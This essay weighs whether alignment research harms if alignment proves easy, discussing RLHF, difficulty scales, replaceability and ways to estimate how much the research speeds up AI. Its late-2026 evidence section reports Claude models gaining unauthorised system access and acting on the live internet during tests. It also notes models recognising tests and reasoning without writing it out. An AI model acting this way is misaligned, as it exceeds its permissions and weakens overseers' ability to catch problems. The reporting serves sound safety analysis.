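# Capability gains from alignment research as a net cost if alignment is easy

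## The claim and the terms it uses

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, or to check whether they do. Much of it exists because researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable, or brings capable systems sooner. That side effect may be worth accepting if alignment is hard and the research averts a disaster. But if alignment would have turned out well with little effort, there was no disaster to avert, so the side effect is most of what the research produced, and the research may have done net harm.

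In a hypothetical example, a team at an AI company worries that its chatbot will learn to deceive people, so it develops a better way to train it. The method also makes the chatbot better at following instructions. More customers pay for it, investors put more money into the company, rivals copy the method, and the industry reaches its next level of capability three months earlier than it otherwise would have. Some years later, researchers find that ordinary product work would have fixed the deception problem anyway. The team's main effect was then to speed up the industry by three months, and whether it did harm depends on whether reaching that level of capability earlier is worse.

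### The argument in five steps

1. Alignment is easy: advanced AI ends up aligned with little or no work beyond what developers would do anyway.
2. So the research averted little or no harm.
3. The research brought capabilities forward.
4. Earlier capabilities are bad on balance.
5. So the research was a net cost.

An easy world is a possible world in which premise 1 is true. A hard world is one in which catastrophe from misaligned AI is likely unless substantial extra alignment work succeeds. Nobody yet knows how close the actual world is to either. Jan Leike of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" and that simple interventions steer current models well, but that aligning systems whose actions people can no longer follow remains an unsolved problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, also from Anthropic,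 accepts that most current language models are pretty well aligned but does not treat this as a reason to worry less. The five steps apply only to easy worlds, so a funder can accept all of them and still pay for alignment research because the actual world may be hard.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 can each fail separately, and the sections below test them in turn. If the research did avert some harm, it was a net cost only if the speed-up caused more harm than the research averted. If the research didn't make any capabilities arrive sooner, or if earlier capabilities are no worse than later ones, there is no cost of this kind.

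Premise 2 follows less directly from premise 1 than the word "so" suggests. Even if alignment turns out well in the end, it can go badly for a while first. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes "optimistic scenarios" in which catastrophic safety failures are very unlikely, and expects alignment work even there to reduce some nearer harms and to show that the systems are safe. Alignment work could also make things less safe. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that techniques for fine control over a model's behaviour may help malicious people as well as well-meaning ones, and treats whether they do so as an empirical question. Worlds where alignment is easy look rather exposed to this problem, since a model that is easy to steer can easily be steered toward harmful ends too. Leike remarks that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude, Anthropic's model,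 that is just as smart.

Premise 3 is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so a list of useful by-products does not establish it. The forum proposal *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* describes how its author passed up ambitious projects for fear of advancing capabilities, and then always saw someone else do the same thing soon afterwards. Where that pattern holds, a researcher adds little to the speed of progress, even if the finding is valuable. Alignment research also uses up resources. In the model of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), capability research, safety research and paying customers compete for the same chips, and computing power spent on safety neither serves a customer nor advances the frontier. A project can therefore slow capabilities by using computing power even as its findings advance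 them.

The most common argument for premise 4 fails if premise 1 is true. People usually fear earlier AI because it leaves less time to solve alignment, but that time matters little if alignment is easy. The case for premise 4 must then rest on other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, the upheaval of widespread automation, or shifts in power between countries. These dangers are real, but delay does not straightforwardly reduce them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* separates step risk, which comes with each gain in capability, from state risk, which builds up for as long as a model of a given capability is in use. Slower research spreads the same gains over more months, so step risk stays the same, state risk grows, and any benefits of the finished technology arrive later. The paper does identify one offsetting advantage of slower research, which is that safety knowledge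 has more time to accumulate before each new level of capability. If alignment is easy, the size of that advantage depends on how much of the knowledge concerns misuse rather than alignment.

### Training, alignment and capabilities

The disputed research mostly concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A language model is a neural network that uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. Developers make one in two broad stages.

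The first is pretraining, in which the model predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each error a little smaller. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips, or more. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones.

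Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into something people can use. Developers can use supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model example answers to imitate, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers that the model produces itself. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers and assign the rewards.

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for tasks where no such check exists. People compare or rate the model's outputs, and developers commonly train a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly.

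Capabilities are what an AI system can do, whatever anyone uses it for. Alignment is whether the system uses those abilities as its developers and users intend. In principle, a system can have either property without the other. For example, a model that writes excellent software but slips a hidden flaw into it is capable and misaligned, while one that honestly tries to write the same software and fails is aligned but not very capable.

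Safety gains and capability gains are hard to separate in practice. A textbook chapter, *Safety and general capabilities*, points out that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, so a capability gain can register as a safety gain. A model that more reliably does what its user asked is also a better product. Separating the two has probably become harder, because developers now get a growing share of their capability gains from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and most practical alignment methods are also applied in post-training.

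Anthropic's categories for its own research show where to expect alignment work to add capabilities. "Capabilities" research makes systems better at tasks of any sort, and the company says it generally does not publish this work, to avoid speeding up progress. "Alignment science" tests whether systems are really aligned. "Alignment capabilities" research falls between the two and develops new training methods, such as RLHF, that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless. The company says these methods are often economically valuable.

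Interpretability, a kind of alignment science, is the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers in its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer a network into steps that a person can follow. They hope an auditor could then recognise a model that behaves well only to pass tests. The same understanding might also help an engineer build a better network.

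A safety evaluation tests whether a model is dangerous or misaligned. Leike describes one that Anthropic relies on heavily. An auditing model is given a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or an imminent shutdown that the target model could prevent only if humans come to harm. The auditing model tries to get the target to misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. This produces a score, which developers then tend to try to raise. If raising it also improves general performance, the test has contributed to capabilities even though its builders didn't train anything.

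All of these are possible sources of capability spillover, which means any case where safety research increases AI capabilities or makes them arrive sooner. The term includes indirect routes, such as the extra investment in the invented case above, and applies whether or not the gain is welcome.

### How the worry developed

The idea of choosing which technologies come first is old. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces an early version to the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, to make aggression impractical.

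The modern form of the idea comes from Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which argues that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to ban, and that for some inventions even a small breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines. Work that helps attack and defence equally counts as neutral.

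Applied to AI, differential development tests whether alignment research advances protection faster than it advances the thing people need protection from. But Bostrom did not include AI among the things to slow down. In the same passage, he says that getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help against other risks, while humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway. If alignment is easy, the dangers of misaligned superintelligence are smaller and his reasoning is stronger. Someone who takes the idea of differential development from Bostrom therefore cannot also cite him for premise 4.

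Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave the worry its technical name two decades later in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophic risks that includes a checklist for researchers. They distinguished two ways a researcher might improve a model on a measure of safety. One raises only the safety measure, while the other also raises the model's general capabilities. They called the capability gain in the second case a "capabilities externality", borrowing the economists' word for an effect that falls on people outside a transaction.

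Hendrycks and Mazeika give three examples of safety goals that overlap with capabilities. Some researchers treat modelling user preferences as a safety goal, but users prefer smarter models, so training towards preferences over general tasks can amount to making the model smarter. Truthfulness combines honesty, well-judged confidence and accuracy, and accuracy is a capability. Anomaly detection, the ability to notice unfamiliar inputs, tends to improve whenever an image classifier becomes more accurate. A researcher can therefore report safety progress that would have happened anyway, although Hendrycks and Mazeika also show that some methods improve anomaly detection without substantial capability gains.

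They held that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, not that capabilities are bad in themselves. They advised safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, preferably with little spillover into capabilities. This advice assumes that there is safety to gain. If alignment is easy, there may be almost none. A project that would have an excellent ratio of safety to capabilities if alignment were hard can then look as bad as a mediocre one, if both bring AI forward by the same amount and earlier AI is harmful.

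In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a meta-analysis of how safety benchmarks relate to general capabilities. They argued that the unclear relationship was confusing researchers about how to contribute. On an alignment forum, the post *Request stop advancing AI capabilities* asked people to stop pushing the frontier directly, but exempted those whose alignment work occasionally advances capabilities as a regretted side effect. A more recent post, *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, calls RLHF "a standard example" of an attempt at alignment that accidentally improved capabilities. People have long argued about this example, mainly over the role of RLHF in ChatGPT. One commenter replied that spillover into general capabilities is not a very large worry, because AI companies already try so hard to train those capabilities directly.

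Most of this debate assumed that alignment is hard, or at least that it might well be. The assumption shows in the harms people cite. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* objects that faster progress leaves less time to campaign for a pause, raise funds for a promising alignment technique, or develop ways of verifying how others use their computing power. Much of the value of that time comes from the danger of misaligned AI. Without that danger, progress would still speed up, but the standard explanation of why this is harmful would no longer apply.

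The easy-world version has had less attention because less seems to be at stake. Anthropic says that in an optimistic scenario the stakes of anything it does are "much lower", since catastrophic failures are unlikely regardless. It adds that its alignment work would then probably speed the arrival of beneficial uses, which agrees with premise 3 but reverses premise 4. This relative neglect is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on, because the choice matters most in worlds where it could prevent a catastrophe. It is harder to justify when assessing whether the work did harm, because even lower stakes can be large if the work changes when advanced AI arrives. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* suggests that the broader trade-off between safety and capabilities may also lack a thorough evaluation because researchers want to keep doing their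 research, and probably would even if they saw a compelling case against it.

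## Which easy world is meant, and what safety benefit is left in it

Premise 2 holds that alignment research averted little or no harm if alignment is easy. How far that is true depends on why alignment is easy, and people who say it is can mean at least three different things:

- Models are safe by default. Developers who build capable systems in the ordinary way end up with systems that do roughly what people want.
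- Existing techniques are enough. Capable systems would be unsafe without methods such as RLHF, but developers already have those methods and need no better ones.
- Companies will do the work for profit. Alignment takes real effort, but unreliable products sell badly, so developers will make that effort whether or not anyone funds safety research.

The people who developed RLHF averted no catastrophe if models are safe by default, but they may have averted one if alignment is easy because existing techniques are enough. If companies would have done the same work for profit, the safety benefit of their work depends on how much later the companies would have done it.

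### How hard alignment might be

In 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment might be. In the optimistic scenario, techniques that existed at the time are largely sufficient, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, a variant in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback by following written principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, and avoiding it takes a substantial but achievable scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

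Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides the same range more finely, into levels based on what would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale).

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions or rewards |
| 2 | RLHF, applied diligently in a wide range of situations |
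| 3 | Constitutional AI, to cover cases that human feedback misses |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability to detect deceptive reasoning |
| 7 | Contained experiments on potentially catastrophic systems |
| 8 | Theory developed in advance, because experiments would be useless or unsafe |
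| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

Safety by default is level 1. Anthropic's optimistic scenario fits levels 2 and 3 better, because the good outcome in it comes from particular techniques. The idea that companies will do the work for profit doesn't fit a single level, because the scale ranks what alignment requires, not who would pay for it. Companies could profit from work as far up the scale as their customers demand. A company selling an AI accountant, for instance, has a commercial reason to want the oversight at level 4, because its customers can't check all the accounts themselves.

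"Enough" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a technique works on systems of any intelligence. Martin also allows a weaker sense, in which the technique works on systems that can themselves reduce the remaining danger, for example by doing alignment research safely. A world can be easy in this weaker sense even if RLHF would eventually fail, because aligned AI systems would find a replacement before then.

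Martin uses the scale to explain the familiar complaint among alignment researchers that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities." Someone who puts the difficulty at level 6 will see RLHF as a way to improve products while hiding their problems. The net-cost claim adds a complaint from the more optimistic side, where someone who puts the difficulty at level 2 will see work on level 6 as a solution to a problem that never arises.

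The two complaints differ because later techniques build on earlier ones. RLHF keeps some of its value if alignment turns out to be harder than level 2, but oversight that relies on interpretability prevents no catastrophe if alignment turns out to be easier than level 6. However, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up to Martin's scale, describes alignment and capabilities research becoming less connected as the difficulty rises. If that is right, the research least useful in an easy world also tends to contribute least to capabilities, which limits the harm it can do there.

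### If existing techniques are enough

RLHF is the standard example of capability spillover, but it is also one of the techniques that make alignment easy in Anthropic's optimistic scenario. A critic who counts RLHF among the reasons alignment turned out to be easy can't also put its safety benefit at zero. Anthropic says that if safety proves quite tractable, its "alignment capabilities" work, which includes RLHF, may be its most impactful research. That is close to the opposite of the net-cost claim. RLHF therefore had some safety benefit in this scenario, but that doesn't settle whether the benefit was larger than the harm from any speed-up.

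RLHF's safety benefit depends on what developers would have used instead. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that it had accelerated AI only a little, partly because training on example answers works nearly as well and "hackier" methods can fix most of the same problems. If these substitutes were nearly as good at making models behave well, RLHF also added less safety than its role in the optimistic scenario suggests.

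Much of Christiano's case for RLHF concerns harder worlds. He argues that researchers can't work productively on difficult alignment problems until they have basic solutions in place, that they learn more about how RLHF might fail by building it than by theorising, and that more ambitious proposals use the same technical ingredients. These benefits mostly disappear if the difficult problems never arise. The direct benefit remains, because RLHF fixed basic alignment problems that Christiano describes as ubiquitous in pretrained models.

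If developers already have the alignment methods they need, developing a better successor to RLHF prevents no catastrophe, though it may still make models more capable. The same research programme can therefore have been worth funding in 2017 and be a net cost today. A funder can't learn much about the next proposal to improve RLHF from evidence about the original work.

One gap in this reasoning is that a sufficient technique helps only if developers use it properly. Level 2 on Martin's scale requires diligence, and a company in a hurry may not be diligent. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says developers could still fail even if they only had to train away easily detectable bad behaviour, although he doesn't expect them to. Some critics consider him too optimistic about that. If they are right, work that gets developers to adopt known methods would still avert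 serious harm even if no new ones are needed.

### If companies would have done the work for profit

Suppose a safety team develops a training method that a company would otherwise have developed a year later to improve its product. The team can claim credit only for the safety benefit of having the method a year earlier. Likewise, it is to blame only for bringing the method's effect on capabilities forward by a year.

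In symbols, let *t* be the number of months by which the project brings the method forward, *h* the harm the method prevents in each of those months, and *c* the harm done by the acceleration that each of those months causes. The project's net value is then

*t* × (*h* − *c*).

If *h* is 10 and *c* is 6, in arbitrary units, a project twelve months ahead of the market has a net value of 48, and a project one month ahead has a net value of 4. If *c* is 15 instead, the values are −60 and −5. Replaceability therefore changes the size of a project's net effect, but not whether that effect is good or harmful.

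A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that work on RLHF was "net-neutral" if people would have done it anyway, and net-negative if they wouldn't have, because of what it did for capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters." By the commenter's logic, he said, scaling up language models would be neutral too, since somebody would eventually have done it for other reasons. He thinks that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner. If people wouldn't have done RLHF anyway, the harm from its effect on capabilities still has to be weighed against its benefits.

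Christiano is right that replaceable work isn't automatically neutral, but that applies to its costs as well as its benefits. If getting RLHF earlier mattered for safety, it could matter for capabilities too. Another commenter recalled that people defending RLHF research in earlier conversations had said that quite likely nobody else would do it. Defenders can't rely on that claim when counting the benefits and then call RLHF inevitable when counting the costs, and critics can't do the reverse.

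The formula also assumes that the method prevents harm at a steady rate, which is probably false for catastrophes. If a method becomes essential only when AI is far more powerful than it is now, and companies would have had it well before then anyway, having it early prevents no catastrophe, but may speed up capabilities from the first month. In this version of the easy world, the safety benefit shrinks much faster than the acceleration, so this version is the most favourable to the net-cost claim.

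Christiano's account of RLHF partly fits this pattern. He says his group worked on it before it was commercially important so that they could get started on the next thing, and that others would have done it later, when it mattered. But he concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed on the models of the time. He had expected that methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge, would start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He finds this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, since researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

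His phrase "in a different way" also allows that the commercial version might have been worse. Christiano thought it worth steering developers towards a cleaner and more flexible method than the makeshift ones they might otherwise have settled on. Companies also have more reason to fix problems that customers notice, such as a chatbot that insults them or ignores their instructions. Customers are much less likely to notice a rare failure, a convincing lie, or harm to someone who isn't a customer. Martin warns that even systems that respond well to human feedback may pursue crude goals, such as raising a company's stock price, because the economy rewards them. The claim that companies would have done the work anyway needs evidence for problems like these.

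### What alignment research is still worth in an easy world

Some benefits remain however easy alignment is, the most obvious being fewer everyday harms. Anthropic listed toxicity, bias, unreliability, dishonesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the problems that had already appeared by 2023. These are worth fixing even if they never lead to a catastrophe, and with over a billion people using AI, a small improvement has a large total benefit. But much of this work also improves the product, so this is the benefit companies are most likely to provide on their own.

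Another remaining benefit is evidence that systems are safe. If nobody can tell a safe system from a dangerous one, the developer of a safe system must either hold it back needlessly or release it without knowing it is safe. With good tests, the developer doesn't face that choice, though the tests may also lead to an earlier release.

Alignment research can also help people find out how hard alignment is, which Anthropic calls one of its top priorities. Martin points out that the danger of people misusing aligned AI doesn't depend on how hard it was to align, so misuse becomes a relatively bigger problem the easier alignment is. If alignment is easy, he would move resources to misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics. Research that showed this early would free people and money for those problems, so it could be well worth doing even though it found nothing wrong.

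Research helps show whether alignment is easy or hard only if its results would differ between the two cases. We would expect a new training method that makes models behave better on familiar tests to do so in an easy world and in most hard ones. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A funder who counts "learning which world we are in" as a benefit should therefore ask whether the project would give a different result if alignment were hard than if it were easy.

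### When alignment work improves performance

Some alignment researchers see capability gains from their work as an advantage. Safety was usually expected to carry an alignment tax, the money or performance developers would have to give up to get an aligned system. If an alignment technique improves performance instead, the tax is negative. These researchers argue that the financial pressure to build more capable AI is too strong to resist, so the best safety techniques are those that companies would adopt out of self-interest. They cite RLHF as an early, imperfect example. It made models both better behaved and more useful, and the leading companies all adopted it.

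The same people surveyed more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. Most disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and most disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities than they turned out to be. But the statements were extreme, as one reader objected. "Some probability" could be one in a million, and "mutually exclusive" allows no overlap. A researcher could reject both statements and still believe that spillover does a lot of harm. The survey is good evidence that few researchers are absolutists, but it gives little indication of how much spillover they would accept.

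RLHF is also a flawed example because developers use it to teach a model both to answer questions helpfully and to refuse dangerous ones. The helpfulness training makes the model more useful, while the refusal training, if anything, makes it slightly less useful. The overall improvement can therefore hide a small positive alignment tax from the refusal training.

A more basic objection is that better performance from alignment work doesn't make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Avoiding a catastrophe depends on how much harder it is to build the nearest safe version of transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. RLHF could improve every chatbot on the market without changing that gap. The supporters accepted this and said they meant techniques so good for both safety and performance that developers abandon the dangerous alternatives, though they don't claim that such a technique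 exists yet.

If alignment is easy, both the objection and the reply matter much less, because developers would build safe systems anyway. A negative alignment tax is then mostly another name for capability spillover. It also explains why companies might do alignment work for profit, since a technique that improves the product needs no charitable funding. The stronger the case that a technique has a negative alignment tax, the less a safety funder adds by paying for it.

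### Evidence from late 2026

The idea that models are safe by default looks hard to defend for current systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how the ordinary product behaves. Still, the alignment problems remained after a great deal of alignment training.

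There is better evidence that existing techniques, or modest extensions of them, can fix measurable problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods significantly reduced the failures while largely preserving general capability. They also worked on tests the agents hadn't trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents.

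If alignment work is becoming this cheap, companies have little excuse not to do it, and safety funders have less reason to pay for it. But Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because public benchmarks could score them. They contrast these failures with problems such as supervising work that people can't judge, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Those problems begin at level 4 on Martin's scale, and the experiment didn't test them.

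Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This counts against the view that existing techniques are enough, since a powerful system will meet many situations that its developers never trained it for. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who check that reasoning may catch fewer problems.

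The overall risk from current models appears to be low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice, but acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at security professionals, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

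Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For premise 1, their reasoning means that the low rating is not much evidence that alignment is easy, because models too weak to cause a catastrophe would be low-risk in a hard world too.

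The limits also may not last. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that danger.

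## How to estimate how much sooner capabilities arrive

However easy alignment is, a project does the kind of harm at issue only if it brings capabilities forward. The harm depends on the project's net acceleration, which is how much sooner a level of capability arrives because of the research, after allowing for what others would have done. Nobody can observe this, because nobody can see a world in which the research never happened. But an assessor can estimate it roughly, either by starting from the size of the whole field and working down or by starting from a single result and working up.

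### How alignment research speeds things up

There are at least six channels. A piece of research can:

- produce a better technique, which makes models more capable or gets the same capability from less computing power
- make a product more usable, so that more people pay for abilities the model already had
- bring in investment, which pays for more chips and researchers
- bring in competitors, who copy the product and push each other to move faster
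- train people who later move to capabilities work
- make a company more willing to deploy a model, that is, to release it for use

The channels affect one another, so adding up a separate estimate for each can count the same speedup more than once. In the invented chatbot case, the method, the money and the rivals together moved the industry forward by three months. An assessor who attributed all three months to each channel and added them up would get nine.

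Staff moves are easy to miss because papers don't report them. Christiano defends the RLHF research itself, but writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that the big argument for a negative impact comes from safety-motivated people helping to train language models. A training programme may speed up capabilities mainly by sending people into this kind of work. If a fellowship trains twenty people and five join capabilities teams, the effect depends on how much better those five are than the people the teams would otherwise have hired.

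Willingness to deploy is different because the model already exists. A company may hold it back because its failures would put customers off, or because the company's leaders fear what it might do. Safety research can remove both reasons. But the leaders would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so they will tend to accept more risk than the public would want. Suppose a company releases a model once it puts the chance of a serious accident below 1%, while the public would want 0.1%. Safety research cuts the chance from 2% to 0.5%. The model is now four times safer, but the public faces a 0.5% risk instead of none, because the company would not have released the earlier version.

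If alignment is easy, the danger from misalignment was always small, and the research only convinces the company of this. A comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* warns that the field can give decision-makers a false sense of safety, since researchers are inclined to speak well of their field, their colleagues and their possible employers. In the easy case the reassurance is correct, at least about misalignment, but it still brings the release forward. The gross effect is the time the company would otherwise have waited. The effect can also be negative, since a safety test that finds a fault may delay a release.

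### Working down from the whole field

Christiano gives the top-down argument in words. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and extra people working at the same time add less and less. He therefore expects incidental progress from safety research to be a small part of total progress, unless the details of a particular case show otherwise. To put a number on this, multiply three things:

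share of research effort × efficiency × discount for parallel work.

The efficiency of alignment research is how much capability progress it yields compared with the same amount of ordinary AI research. If alignment research is 2% of the research effort and 20% as efficient, it accounts for 0.4% of progress. Each year of alignment research then brings capabilities forward by 0.4% of a year, or about a day and a half.

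The discount accounts for people getting in each other's way, duplicating work or waiting for the same chips. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of the number of people working at once, doubling the workforce makes progress only 41% faster, and removing a small fraction of the workforce slows progress by about half that fraction. That corresponds to a discount of 0.5, which reduces the estimate to about 0.7 days per year. Both the 20% and the 0.5 are illustrative guesses, so it helps to try other values.

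The evidence for the share of effort is better. The 2% comes from *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis of research up to the end of 2023 by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks scientific publications. More recent ETO data imply a slightly higher share, about 2.8%. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024 and puts them at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine at roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in all.

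The share is higher at the field's leading conferences. At ICLR and ICML, 8.3% of the papers accepted in 2026 were about safety, according to a count in which a language model sorted papers by title and abstract. The 2026 figure excludes the third main conference, NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place when the count was made. In 2019, the share across all three was 0.3%.

| Safety's share of research | Days per year at 20% efficiency | With a discount of 0.5 |
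|---|---|---|
| 2% (all AI research, to 2023) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 2.8% (all AI research, 2019–2024) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 8.3% (conference papers, 2026) | 6.1 | 3.0 |

None of these shares is quite right. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that comparing the sizes of the two fields understates what alignment researchers contribute, because most machine-learning researchers are making local progress on their own problems, with little thought of very powerful AI. ETO's figures partly support this. The two million articles include all that medical research, and only about 130,000 are on large language models. If just a quarter of AI research mattered for frontier capabilities, and all the safety research did, a share of 2.8% would become about 11%. But ETO defines safety very broadly, so many of its 56,000 safety articles probably have little to do with alignment.

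Publications also leave out much of the most important work. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorted the published output of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by topic and found safety's share falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Commenters pointed out that the Anthropic count missed posts on the company's separate alignment site, and that leading companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Safety may therefore make up a far larger share of a company's published research than of all its research.

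Even so, it is hard to get a large estimate from this method. For alignment research to bring capabilities forward by a month each year, it would have to make up about 8% of the relevant effort, with no discount, and advance capabilities as effectively as research aimed at advancing them. The case for an effect that large would have to rely on something the formula leaves out, most obviously investment. A result that persuades investors to spend billions has a much larger effect than the hours spent on it would suggest.

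### Working up from a single result

The second method can include investment, since it follows a particular result wherever it leads:

net acceleration = gross lead × (1 − replaceability) × (1 − share lost to overhang).

The gross lead is how much sooner the capability arrives than it would if nobody ever produced the result. Replaceability is the share of the effect that someone else would have produced at about the same time. Overhang is unused potential that builds up during a delay and makes later progress faster, which makes up for part of any delay.

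If a training method has a gross lead of eight weeks, replaceability is 60%, and overhang removes 25% of the remaining effect, the net acceleration is 8 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 2.4 weeks. Omitting both corrections would overstate the effect more than threefold.

The effect of replaceability depends on which capability the assessor cares about. If a rival would have found the same method a year later, the industry has an eight-week lead during that year. After that, the lead disappears, except for any lasting changes the method caused in the meantime, such as new companies or larger budgets. So the method may bring next year's models forward by weeks but hardly affect when much more powerful systems arrive ten years from now. Premise 4 usually concerns the later systems, so an estimate based on next year's models is likely to be too high.

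Christiano suggests estimating how many dollars of investment a result brought forward, and by how long. Suppose spending on AI grows by 50% a year and a popular product permanently raises it by 1%. Spending then reaches each level about nine days sooner than it otherwise would have. Capabilities would probably arrive less than nine days sooner, because they also depend on things that money can't buy immediately, such as experienced researchers and new chip factories. If the increase lasts only a year, the effect is even smaller.

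The overhang term is the easiest to abuse. Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt once they noticed. Likewise, if companies delay spending on larger models, they can later increase it faster from a lower base. He thinks such effects "claw back most of the benefits" of going slower. If "most" means 60%, the estimate in the example falls from 2.4 weeks to 1.3.

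This may be right, but anyone who wants to justify work on capabilities can use the same reasoning. *What just happened?*, an essay on how the boundary between alignment and capabilities research eroded, says that goals such as "preventing overhangs" leave even more room for deception than the goal of advancing alignment. An assessor should therefore ask exactly what would have accumulated during the delay. A growing stock of cheap chips is a plausible overhang, but skills that engineers acquire only by training large models are not, because delaying the training also delays the learning. If nobody can identify the unused potential, it seems safer to set this term to zero and see whether the project still looks acceptable.

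### Turning a better score into time

The gross lead is hard to estimate because researchers report better scores, not weeks saved. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found a way to put very different improvements on one scale. They called it the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. There are four steps:

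1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure its performance with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary model trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20, although the extra training typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

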